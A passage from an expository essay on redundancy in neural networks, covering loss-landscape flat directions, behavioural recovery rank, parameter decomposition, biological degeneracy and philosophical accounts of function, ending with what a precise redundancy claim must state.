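$$f(x) = (a + b)\,x, \qquad a = b = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The network outputs $x$. Only the sum of the weights matters, so two weights do what one number could do. To see this in the loss, take half the average squared difference between the changed network's outputs and the original ones (the half cancels a 2 that appears on differentiating):

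$$L(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a + b - 1)^2\, M, \qquad M = \text{mean}(x^2)$$

The second derivatives of $L$ measure how sharply it curves as the weights change. Arranged in a matrix, called the Hessian, they are

$$H = M \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions along which the curvature acts separately, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. The eigenvalue is $2M$ along $(1, 1)$, where both weights rise together, and 0 along $(1, -1)$, where one weight rises by as much as the other falls. The second is called a flat direction because moving the weights along it leaves the loss unchanged, at least for small steps.

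Moving the weights $(a, b)$ along the flat direction from $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ to $(0, 1)$ removes the first weight and leaves the output at $x$. But setting $a$ to zero while $b$ stays at $\tfrac12$ halves the output. This change, $(-\tfrac12, 0)$, is the sum of a flat step $(-\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, which doesn't affect the output, and a steep step $(-\tfrac14, -\tfrac14)$, which causes the entire drop.

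Removing weights and then readjusting the remaining ones tests whether computing the function requires that many weights, which is also the subject of Sussmann's theorem. Ablation removes a weight without readjustment, so it tests only whether the rest of the network, as training left it, can compute the function without that weight.

### Flat directions from dependent gradients

Two forum posts from 2022 tried to explain flat directions in terms of what a network computes on its training data. The motivation was to understand training, which may be more likely to end in a broad, flat region of low loss (a basin) than in a narrow one.

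*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022) calls the list of rates at which the output on an input changes with each weight the behavioural gradient of that input. In the two-weight network this list is $(x, x)$, which is $(1, 1)$ for the input 1 and $(2, 2)$ for the input 2. To first order, a small change of weights leaves the output on an input the same if the change is perpendicular to that input's gradient. Each input therefore rules out at most one dimension of change, so a network with $N$ weights, $k$ inputs and one output has at least $N - k$ flat directions. It has more if some gradients are weighted sums of others. Here $(2, 2)$ is twice $(1, 1)$, so the second input rules out no further changes.

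The post attributes such dependence to lost information. If two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, the gradients of all later weights are the same for both, and only the gradients of earlier weights can differ. ReLU neurons make this more likely because they turn all negative values into zero.

The count also shows that a flat direction may mean little. The post's experiments used networks with about 20 weights and four training examples. Such a network has at least 16 flat directions regardless of how it works, because four examples can constrain at most four directions. Even with plenty of data, a direction may be flat only because of the sample, for example when two weights multiply inputs that are always equal in that sample.

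One commenter objected that the central result is a standard theorem about smooth functions, so it would be surprising if it revealed much about neural networks. The commenter also noted that the link to the Hessian assumed squared error, and doubted that dependent gradients must come from lost information. The most damaging objection for the study of redundancy was that a network's behaviour can change while its loss stays the same. Suppose a network with a single weight $\theta$ outputs $\cos\theta$ on one input and $\sin\theta$ on another, and the right answer is 0 both times. The squared errors add up to 1 for every $\theta$, so the loss is flat, but the outputs change from 1 and 0 at $\theta = 0$ to 0 and 1 at $\theta = \pi/2$.

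The author replied that this cannot happen in a network that fits every training label exactly, because only one set of outputs then has zero loss. That is correct, but it doesn't cover networks that still make errors on their training data.

In the second post, McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, read the Hessian as a table of overlaps between features. Their example is

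$$f(x) = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x + \theta_2 \cos x$$

with the gradient $(1, x, \cos x)$. Each entry of the gradient is a feature. Each entry of the Hessian is, up to a constant, the product of two features summed over the training data. An eigenvalue of zero means that some feature is a weighted sum of the others on those data, so the network has fewer independent features than weights. In the two-weight network, both features are $x$.

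If this reading held in general, a flat direction would come close to revealing a duplicated computation. A commenter objected to its notion of a feature. The example is special because the output is linear in the weights, so each weight multiplies a fixed function of the input. In most networks, a weight's gradient also depends on the other weights. Two weights in series show what can then go wrong:

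$$g(x) = a\,b\,x, \qquad a = b = 1$$

At these values, the gradient $(bx, ax)$ is $(x, x)$. The Hessian, and therefore its flat direction, is the same as for the sum, and by this definition the two weights have identical features. But the weights are applied one after the other, so setting either to zero makes the output 0.

Bushnaq answered that the gradients describe an approximation of the network as a single large linear layer, for very small changes in the weights. He called the result "just a suggestive hint" that overlap on the training data is the right way to define independent features. The commenter had also objected that the derivation treats the output as a single number, but later conceded that this mattered less than it had seemed.

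### Comparing behaviour instead of loss

A different loss removes the objection that behaviour can change unnoticed. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the behavioural loss of weights $\theta$ relative to the trained weights $\theta^*$ as

$$L_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x \in D} \big\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta^*}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

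It is zero only if every output on the dataset is unchanged. In the example with the sine and cosine, starting from $\theta^* = 0$, it is $1 - \cos\theta$, which rises as soon as $\theta$ moves away from 0. The trained weights always lie at its minimum, even if training stopped early and the network still makes mistakes.

Bushnaq and colleagues then count how many weights the network effectively has, with a tool from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the region of weight space where the behavioural loss is below $\varepsilon$. The effective parameter count is

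$$N_{\text{eff}}(\varepsilon) = 2\,\varepsilon\,\frac{d}{d\varepsilon} \log V(\varepsilon)$$

For the two-weight network, the region is a strip around the line $a + b = 1$ with width proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The logarithm of the volume therefore grows half as fast as the logarithm of $\varepsilon$, so the count is 1. In general, if some weights can vary freely and the loss grows with the square of each remaining weight, the count is the number of remaining weights.

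The standard theory lets $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero, so that only exact equivalence counts. Bushnaq and colleagues keep $\varepsilon$ finite so that they can ignore some of the noise in a trained network. They illustrate this with a single weight whose loss is $c^2 w^2 + w^4$, where $c$ is small. With $c = 0.1$, the two terms are equal at $w = 0.1$, where each is 0.0001. The effective parameter count is 1 at much smaller losses, where the squared term dominates, and ½ at much larger ones, where the fourth-power term dominates. The number of flat directions therefore depends on a tolerance, as removability does. They leave the choice of tolerance open, but suggest, for instance, the typical difference between networks trained on the same task from different random starts.

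They also identify three structures inside a network that create flat directions:

- The activations in a layer may be linearly dependent, as in the units that Casper and colleagues call redundant. Changes to the neurons' outgoing weights can then offset one another.
- Later layers may respond to only some combinations of a layer's neurons. What the layer delivers in the other combinations can then change freely.
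- Several ReLU neurons may be active on exactly the same inputs. Together they act on those inputs like a linear layer, so one can take in a little of what another reads, provided that an outgoing weight compensates.

Of these cases, only the first sometimes involves copies. The activations $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_1 + h_2$ are linearly dependent even if no two of them are alike. In the third case, one neuron might respond to temperature and another to pressure, as long as both are active together. Attention heads are similar to the product $abx$. Each head uses one matrix to read from the residual stream and another to write back to it, and only the product of the two affects the output. Changes to one matrix can therefore offset changes to the other, even though the two matrices do different jobs.

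### The behavioural recovery rank

Matveev and colleagues used the behavioural loss to measure how many directions in weight space a trained network needs. They sorted the eigenvectors of the loss's Hessian by eigenvalue, with the directions that most affect behaviour first. Starting from a reference point, usually all weights at zero, they restored only the part of the trained weights that lies along the first $k$ directions. The behavioural recovery rank is the smallest $k$ at which the network performs within a chosen tolerance. For the two half-weights the rank is 1, since $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ lies entirely along $(1, 1)$, although pruning without readjustment would have to keep both weights.

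In the main experiment, "student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden neurons learned to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network with ten hidden neurons and random weights. Each extra neuron added 21 weights to the student. The recovery rank grew by 10.8 directions per added neuron while the student was narrower than the teacher, but by only 1.7 once it was at least as wide. The researchers also estimated from the data where the slope changes and got 9.5 neurons, close to the teacher's ten.

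Pruning did not follow this pattern. Matveev and colleagues tried deleting the smallest weights, weights judged unimportant from the curvature, and whole neurons one after another. With all three methods, the number of weights that had to be kept continued to grow after the student became larger than the teacher. They cite this difference as evidence that redundancy is spread over combinations of weights.

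They also tested how much of the gap came from leaving the remaining weights unchanged. After each deletion, they recalculated the student's output weights to best fit the training answers. The number of weights kept then levelled off when they deleted whole neurons, while it still rose for the other two methods. So part of the redundancy that pruning had missed was of the kind in the half-weights, where a neuron becomes dispensable once the others adjust. But refitting the output layer is a large intervention, because it holds about half of a student's weights. Even with refitting, all three methods kept more weights than the smallest number of directions the team found. The team reached that number by ranking directions by how far the trained weights extend along them as well as by curvature, which roughly halved the recovery rank.

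However, the gap between the two counts does not measure the number of duplicate weights. The product network $abx$ with $a = b = 1$ also has a recovery rank of 1, although it needs both weights. The rank also depends on how the weights express the function. With $a = 2$ and $b = \tfrac12$, the product network still outputs $x$, but its one sensitive direction is now $(1, 4)$. Restoring only the part of $(2, \tfrac12)$ along that direction gives weights of about $(0.24, 0.94)$ and an output of about $0.22x$, so the rank is 2 at any strict tolerance.

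Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the network's function unchanged. Matveev and colleagues note that this rescaling gives each hidden neuron its own flat direction and can change the recovery rank. A student with 20 hidden neurons therefore has at least 20 flat directions, even if no two neurons are similar.

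On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the recovery rank instead kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of weights, although accuracy stayed between 95.3% and 97.1%. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 to 160 neurons each and between 26,506 and 152,970 weights. The researchers consider this result consistent with networks that still use the extra width. The evidence is limited because they trained only one network per width and, to reduce computation, set the target at no more than 92% accuracy, about what a linear classifier achieves.

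The MNIST experiment also used a different reference point, the network's random starting weights instead of zero. When the team made the same change in the teacher experiment, the rank flattened less clearly and kept rising at the strictest tolerances, so the task may not account for all of the difference in results.

Another limit is that curvature describes the loss only near the trained weights, but keeping only a few directions can move the network far from them. Matveev and colleagues compared the loss predicted from the curvature with the actual loss. The prediction was too high for small $k$ and, in students wider than the teacher, too low for large $k$. Storing the network in this form also doesn't save memory, because each direction is a list as long as the full set of weights.

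### Splitting weights into removable parts

Flat directions are defined over a whole dataset, but a set of weights may matter on some inputs and not on others. Parameter decomposition tries to find such sets by splitting a trained network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, with as few parts as possible in use on any one input.

The first such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (2025), gave every part a value for each weight in the network and used gradients to estimate which parts an input used. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three faults in this method: each part took as much memory as the network, gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a part, and the researcher had to guess beforehand how many parts an input needs. The paper's replacement method splits each weight matrix into rank-one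 matrices, each of which computes one weighted sum of the incoming activations and scales a fixed output pattern by it.

Each part $c$ receives a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each input $x$. The method multiplies the part by

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always stays whole, and a part with importance 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. The output must stay nearly the same for every choice of the random numbers. A penalty on the sum of $g_c(x)^p$, for some positive $p$, pushes the importances down. Since measuring them directly would take too long, small auxiliary networks learn to predict them.

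By this definition, a part is unimportant on an input if removing it, wholly or partly, together with any selection of the other unimportant parts, does not change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this is a stricter requirement than flatness, because the part must be removable all the way to zero. The two weights in the product $abx$ would not meet this requirement.

The method worked on small networks whose structure the researchers knew. One of these networks compresses five quantities into two dimensions. The method could use up to 20 parts to describe it but used only five, each matching the weights for one quantity.

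Redundancy makes the definition harder to apply. Suppose that either of two parts can be removed but not both, as in a total capped at 1. Let the parts lie in different weight matrices, so that the method can't merge them, and let each deliver 1. With the multipliers in place, the output is

$$\min(1,\; m_A + m_B)$$

The lowest values the multipliers can take are $g_A$ and $g_B$, so the output is safe only if $g_A + g_B \ge 1$. The two parts can't both be unimportant. What the method reports depends on the penalty:

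| Penalty | Importances 1 and 0 | Importances ½ and ½ | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = \tfrac12$ | 1 | 1.41 | 1 and 0 |
| $p = 1$ | 1 | 1 | neither |
| $p = 2$ | 1 | 0.5 | ½ and ½ |

With $p$ below 1, one of two duplicate parts counts as fully important and the other as irrelevant, and nothing in the network determines which. With $p$ above 1, the two parts share the importance equally. Neither result directly shows that each part can replace the other.

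If $B$ is a dormant backup that supplies whatever $A$ fails to supply, the output is $m_A + (1 - m_A)\,m_B$, which is fully preserved if either importance is 1. The penalty is the same in either case, so the method could just as well mark the idle backup as important and the working part as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that because of self-repair, a network may still produce its output after losing a part that counts as important under their definition.

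*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which presents the successor method, tests removals more severely by using an adversary of the kind described earlier to choose how much of each unimportant part to remove. Under its rule, two parts that cancel each other both count as important, because removing only one changes the output.

They insist on every combination because a lookup table with no relation to how the network computes could satisfy a weaker rule. One could invent a separate part for each training example, fit it to reproduce the network's output on that example, and call all other parts unimportant there. This fails under the stricter rule because adding back the parts for other examples would change the output.

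Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It produced about 10,000 active parts, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. When unimportant parts were removed at random, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84. The adversary did far more damage, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 after 20 rounds of searching and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts are therefore vital to the output. The researchers would like more robustness, but not complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit noise.

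The method also has difficulty with two parts that always work together. If the half-weights $a$ and $b$ belong to the same matrix, the method can put both into one part, which its objective favors over keeping two. That part would be important on every input except $x = 0$, and its importance would not show that it contains two equal halves.

### Different jobs along one flat direction

The sum and the product discussed earlier are the easiest way to judge whether a flat direction can show that two sets of weights do the same job. In the following table, "alone" means that the other weight is zero.

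| Network and weights | Output | $a$ alone | $b$ alone | Shared job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, ½ and ½ | $x$ | $x/2$ | $x/2$ | Yes |
| Sum, 1 and 0 | $x$ | $x$ | 0 | No |
| Sum, 5.5 and −4.5 | $x$ | $5.5x$ | $-4.5x$ | No |
| Product, 1 and 1 | $x$ | 0 | 0 | No |

All four have the same Hessian and the same flat direction, $(1, -1)$. The three sums are the half-copies, the idle copy and the weight-balanced copies from earlier, while in the product each weight depends on the other. The curvature at a single point can't distinguish these cases. It shows only that a small change in one weight can offset a small change in the other.

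For the sum, the flat path is a straight line through $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so either weight could be set to zero if the other were readjusted. For the product, the path is the curve $ab = 1$, on which neither weight reaches zero. A straight step from $(1, 1)$ along $(1, -1)$ soon leaves that curve, since $(1 + t)(1 - t) = 1 - t^2$.

A path may change only two sets of weights and keep the output the same on all relevant inputs. If the first set is zero at one point on that path and the second is zero at another, then each set can replace the other once someone adjusts it. That is enough for an engineer who is free to edit the weights. But the half-weights, the idle weight and the opposing weights all lie on the same line, so an experimenter can't tell even from the whole path what the two sets are doing at their present values. The experimenter still has to silence each set in turn and compare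 the outputs. In a large network, the path may also change many other weights, as with the ReLU neuron whose removal took three different neurons to offset, and then it doesn't identify any one second set as the replacement.

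## What a fuller account of redundancy has to specify

A smoke detector and a heat detector set off the same alarm in an open fire, but only the smoke detector sets it off in a smouldering one. Biologists distinguish such pairs from true duplicates, and the distinction helps settle what a claim about redundancy in a neural network should include.

### Redundancy and degeneracy in biology

Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. In the genetic code, for example, several different triplets of DNA letters stand for the same amino acid. Redundancy in the strict biological sense is duplication, in which identical elements do the same thing. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*,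 separate the two because different structures may produce different outputs in another context. (Research on weight space uses "degeneracy" in another sense, for the many settings of the weights that compute the same function.)

Some biologists use "redundancy" for what Edelman and Gally would call degeneracy. Mizusaki and O'Donnell (2021), in *Neural circuit function redundancy in brain disorders*, apply the word to brain circuits that perform the same function with vastly different components. In one of their examples, four groups of mice each had a different mutation linked to autism. In all four groups, the inhibitory input to certain neurons had fallen more than the excitatory input, yet the neurons responded to stimulation as strongly as those of normal mice. Mizusaki and O'Donnell warn that circuits that work alike may still react differently to the same drug or stress.

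Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, describe experiments that tested for such a difference. A small circuit in the crab drives the rhythm of the gastric mill, the teeth in its stomach. Experimenters can start the rhythm by stimulating one particular neuron or by applying a peptide (a short chain of amino acids). The two rhythms are comparable, although different neurons and mechanisms produce them. A hormone affected the two rhythms differently, even though it acted on the same electrical current in the same neuron in both cases. Input from a sense organ affected both in much the same way, so an experimenter who had tried only that input would have found no difference.

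Paclet and Duprat conclude that degeneracy is a relative property, like solubility, which depends on the solvent. Whether two mechanisms count as redundant or degenerate depends on the system, the output and the perturbation. In a simulated spinal circuit that moves an elbow, whether feedback from the tendons was dispensable depended on the output. When the circuit's developers removed that feedback, it could still produce a smaller range of smooth movements, but it never produced the three-phase pattern of muscle activity typical of fast movements.

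### An information measure

Tononi and colleagues proposed measuring both properties with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The experimenter injects random noise into one group of components at a time and computes the mutual information between that group and the output. Because the noise comes from outside, any resulting change in the output must come from the disturbed group, whereas an ordinary correlation could also arise from the output feeding back on the group.

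Let $I_k$ be the average information for groups of $k$ components, out of $n$ in all. In the form that Paclet and Duprat give, redundancy and degeneracy are

$$R = n I_1 - I_n, \qquad D = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left( I_k - \frac{k}{n}\, I_n \right)$$

$R$ is the amount by which the separate contributions exceed the joint one. $D$ compares each group's information with the share it would have if information grew in proportion to group size.

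Suppose that there are four components and that each can push a point back and forth along a line. If we count what one component carries as 1 and ignore small corrections, three arrangements give these values:

| Arrangement | $I_1$ | $I_2$ | $I_3$ | $I_4$ | $R$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pushes its own point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All push one point along the same line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
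| All push one point on a plane, in four different directions | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the last row, any two components can move the point anywhere on the plane, so the other two are spare even though all four are different. By the measure, this arrangement has the most degeneracy and the four copies have the most redundancy, as intended.

But the copies also score 1.5 for degeneracy. If each of $n$ copies carries all the information $I$, then $D = (n-1)I/2$, which is half of $R$. This contradicts Paclet and Duprat's claim that a fully redundant system is not degenerate because the terms of the formula cancel. With only two components, $D$ is always half of $R$, so it can't distinguish a pair of copies from a degenerate pair. The two-component case is the one that matters when someone asks whether $B$ does the job of $A$. $R$ has a weakness too, which Paclet and Duprat acknowledge. Information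 that appears only when components act together lowers $R$, so a value of 0 may hide a real overlap.

They propose computing $D$ twice for the same spinal circuit, once with muscle activation as the output and once with the movement produced. They expect the second value to be higher because different muscle forces can produce the same movement, and they attribute the difference to the body. They report no measurements yet. They also say a lower second value could only be an error, which seems wrong. If the arm were in a cast, the movement would carry no information about any neuron, and the second value would be 0 no matter how degenerate the circuit was.

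### What counts as a job

All these definitions rely on the idea of the same function, and philosophers disagree about what a function is. On the causal-role account, which Robert Cummins sets out in *Functional Analysis* (1975), a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the whole, within an analysis that explains that ability. In an analysis of how blood circulates, for example, the heart's function is to pump.

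The rival account, which philosophers call the selected-effects account, defines a thing's function by its history. Larry Wright, in *Functions* (1973), proposes that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts exist because they pump, not because they make a sound, so pumping is their function. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), defines an organ's function as what its ancestors did that led to more copies of that kind of organ.

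The accounts disagree about a component that training kept for one function but that now also serves another. Suppose training keeps an attention head because it copies names, which lowers the loss. Later, a second head learns to copy names too, and another layer starts using the first head's output to classify whether a text is a story. Deleting the first head would then leave name copying intact but disrupt the story classification.

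On Cummins's account, the first head has two functions, one relative to each ability, and the second head shares only one of them. On a selected-effects account, the first head's function is to copy names, at least until training has preserved the head because it helps judge stories. A supporter of that account could therefore say that the second head performs the first head's function, even though deleting the first head harms performance.

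The selected-effects account and Cummins's account also disagree about dormant backups. If nothing failed during training, training can't have kept a head because it steps in after failures. Under the selected-effects account, stepping in would then be an accidental effect, but under Cummins's it would be a function because it contributes to the network's ability to withstand damage. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so this case may be real.

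The historical accounts also fit training imperfectly. Training adjusts one set of weights and doesn't copy successful parts, so Wright's formula applies more easily than Millikan's. A weight may keep its value because nothing ever changed it, in which case nothing the weight does explains why it is there.

The formula for a shared job depends only on what components do now, as does Cummins's account of function. Critics often call his account too permissive, because almost anything a system depends on contributes to its abilities. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to validating claims about circuits, gives the example of a power line to a factory. Cutting the line stops production, but the line doesn't carry out any particular manufacturing step.

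The guide recommends double dissociation, a test from neuropsychology. The experimenter shows that removing one component impairs task X but not task Y, and that removing another impairs Y but not X. When components back each other up, the experimenter would first have to disable the backup and then check which tasks are impaired by removing the remaining component.

### Adding by table and adding by carrying

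Even a complete test of a network's current behaviour may not show whether two components do the same job. Suppose a network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99. One component looks up the answer in a table with an entry for each of the 10,000 pairs. Another adds the digits column by column, carrying 1 when a column reaches 10. A later layer can take the sum from either component.

The two components agree on every possible input, so no untested input within the task could separate them. Removing either one is harmless, and removing both is not. Each alone gives the same output as the other alone. They also pass the exchange of values, since each supplies the other problem's sum when the experimenter gives it the value from that problem. By the formula for a shared job, with the 10,000 pairs as its range, they share a job. Yet they respond differently to other changes:

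| Change | Table | Carrying |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the stored answer for 47 + 38 | That one sum is wrong | There is no stored answer to overwrite |
| Hold the carry from the units column at 0 | There is no carry to hold | 4,500 sums are too small by 10, including 47 + 38 |
| Ask for 123 + 456 | There is no entry | 579, if the component can handle a third column |

Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 add up to 10 or more. Each pair occurs in 100 of the 10,000 sums, which gives the figure of 4,500.

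If two components of a network both add but use different mechanisms, an engineer who wants a spare adder has one, and the difference may even be useful. Aircraft designers sometimes combine dissimilar computers so that one design fault can't disable them all. But a researcher explaining how the network adds would be wrong to describe the components as two copies of one mechanism.

Each difference in mechanism appears in the table either as an input outside the range or as an intervention on a step inside a component. "Same mechanism" can therefore mean something testable, namely that the two components go through corresponding steps and that interfering with corresponding steps has the same effect.

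That meaning depends on how finely one describes the steps. Two carrying components may differ in whether they represent the carry as 1 or as 10, and at a fine enough scale no two neurons in a brain are alike. Paclet and Duprat use an example from a review of degeneracy to show that the scale can decide whether components count as redundant or degenerate. When a neuron receives four inputs, each strong enough to make it fire, the review calls the inputs redundant. When the inputs are weaker and only certain combinations make the neuron fire, the review calls the combinations degenerate. The input neurons are the same in both cases, and only their connection strengths differ. Casper and colleagues' weight-balanced units pose the same problem, since they are copies in their activity but not when their outgoing weights are included.

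### The terms of a claim

In each of these examples, a change in one condition changes the verdict on components that haven't themselves changed. A claim of redundancy therefore needs to state five things:

1. The inputs it covers. The two detectors are interchangeable if smoke and heat always come together, but not in a smouldering fire.
2. The output measured and the tolerance. Tendon feedback is dispensable for smooth movement but not for the three-phase pattern, and in the simulated fly one neuron could replace another at a tolerance of 0.10 but not at 0.05.
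3. The interventions allowed. Yavuz's neurons looked important when set to zero and removable when they received values from other questions.
4. Whether the rest of the network may readjust. Neither of two half-copies is removable as the network stands, but either is once someone doubles the other's outgoing weight.
5. Whether it asserts the same behaviour or the same mechanism, and if the same mechanism, at what level of detail.

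A claim about two heads, $A$ and $B$, could then read as follows. On texts drawn independently from last month's use of the model, the predictions with only $A$ working differ from those with only $B$ working by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.01 nats. In each case, the other head is held at its average output and no weights change. With 95% confidence, this holds for all but 0.03% of such texts, and silencing both heads changes the predictions by more than 0.01 nats on a stated share of them. This claim covers only behaviour and is longer than "A is redundant", but another researcher could check it.

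The tests described so far support claims of different strength:

| Test | Claim it supports | Question still open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating $A$ and comparing the average loss | The network scores as well without $A$ on this dataset | Did individual answers change? |
| Ablating $A$ and comparing each output | The network behaves the same without $A$ on these inputs | Did $A$ do anything? |
| Ablating $A$ and $B$ together | The harm from losing $A$ depends on whether $B$ is present | Do they do the same thing? |
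| Substitution with a free scale | An adjusted $B$ can make up for $A$ | Does $B$ cover for $A$ as it is? |
| Comparing $A$ alone with $B$ alone | Each gives the same output on these inputs | Do they carry the same information? |
| Exchanging values between inputs | Their information is interchangeable on these inputs | How does each compute it? |
| A path on which each of two sets of weights reaches zero | The network can do without either set after readjustment | What does each do at its present values? |
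| Proof over a region | The compared networks agree throughout the region | What happens outside it? |
| Intervening on steps inside $A$ and $B$ | They work alike at that level of detail | Do they differ at a finer level? |

The tests can't be ranked so that each one includes all those below it. A proof over a region may cover far more inputs than an exchange of values but establish less about how the components work.

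*The Neuroscience Lens* points out that the damage from an ablation may partly reflect the network's inability to route around the loss. The guide contrasts this with injured animals, which it describes as unable to adapt. That description is doubtful, since patients often recover some abilities after brain damage. An account of redundancy in biology therefore has just as much need to state whether the remaining parts may readjust.

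### Different explanations that pass the same tests

In practice, researchers seldom know the mechanism in advance, and several candidates may fit their results. The function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, has only four standard inputs. Both of these formulas compute it correctly:

$$|x_1 - x_2| \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

On the further input $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, the first gives 0 and the second gives $\tfrac12$.

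The forum series *Which Circuit is it?* describes experiments with small networks trained on XOR. A network with two hidden layers of two neurons is small enough to check every subcircuit, meaning every choice of neurons and connections to keep. Many subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth entry, describes an attempt to choose between candidate subcircuits by swapping values between inputs. Two of its scores measure what happens when the subcircuit's values change, and several subcircuits scored perfectly on both. The other two measure what happens when values in the rest of the network change, and one choice of neurons did best on both. However, different sets of connections between those neurons received the same score, so it remained unclear which connections belonged to the explanation. The entry reports these scores only for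 the four standard inputs, and a wider range of inputs might have separated some of the candidates. Still, the tests did not single out one explanation even in this case, which is about as easy as a researcher could hope for.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar problem in language models. They studied a copying task in which a model that has seen A B C D should continue a later A B C with D. They varied only how common the tokens were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they ran an automatic circuit search three times in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

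Connections found for one band also worked for the others, even though the circuits for different bands contained different connections. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and the models' internal values were interchangeable between bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent separation between rare and common tokens "phantom specialization". Where either of two connections would do, as at an OR gate, a small difference between inputs can decide which one the search keeps. The researchers compare the leftover connections to spandrels, the biological term for by-products that selection did not favour.

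To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small transformers to copy from the text after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. In the main experiment, the comparison between bands could still have missed a small advantage. The smallest advantage it had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model.

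The choice of intervention mattered here too. A common test of a circuit keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that the search rejected. This test raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over one that kept only the selected connections, and hid how the circuits differed.

The study is good evidence that two different lists of connections need not mean two mechanisms. It is weaker evidence that the circuits compute in exactly the same way, since Bayat Makou and colleagues did not examine separate positions in the text or features inside a component. The table and the carrying component would also have passed a test on small and large numbers from 0 to 99.

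### Understanding as prediction

Understanding a component lets a researcher predict results that nobody has measured. A complete list of the network's 10,000 sums gives every answer in range, but it doesn't show what the network will answer for 123 + 456 or what will happen if someone damages a particular neuron. Someone who knows that a component computes the carry can predict that holding the carry at 0 will change the answer to 47 + 38 from 85 to 75 and leave the answer to 42 + 35 at 77.

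Such predictions also test the explanation severely. If the researcher predicts which 4,500 sums will go wrong, and by how much, those errors are very unlikely to appear by luck. Getting 4,500 correct sums from the undamaged network would be much weaker evidence that it carries, because a lookup table would produce them too.

A confirmed explanation can justify some claims about inputs outside the sample. If a researcher has established that the same mechanism handles every column of digits, success on two-digit numbers is a reason to expect success on three-digit numbers. The component may still fail because the network has no place to store a third digit. The prediction therefore depends on knowing which conditions the mechanism needs, and an experimenter can test those conditions directly instead of waiting for a rare input to cause a failure.

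This kind of understanding doesn't require a single correct diagram of the network. If two circuits predict the same results for every input and intervention of interest, choosing between them doesn't improve those predictions. If they predict different results for some input or intervention, researchers can test that case next.

### The objection from pruning

Pruning requires only the weakest claim of redundancy, so an engineer doesn't need the fuller account for that purpose. Tests of mechanism take a lot of work, and the engineer would delete the same head whatever the results.

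However, the five items don't require the engineer to run stronger tests. The engineer has already chosen a benchmark, an acceptable drop in accuracy, a method of removal and whether to train the model further afterwards, and claims only that behaviour stays good enough. The engineer can report this in one sentence: "After retraining, the model without these heads loses less than half a point of accuracy on this benchmark." Anyone can still call the heads redundant in the dictionary sense that Roger cited.

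A reader who sees only the word "redundant", rather than the full sentence, can't tell that the rest of the network was retrained or that the benchmark contained no French. They may not realize that the engineer's result doesn't justify removing the same heads from the original model or leaving them out of an explanation of it.
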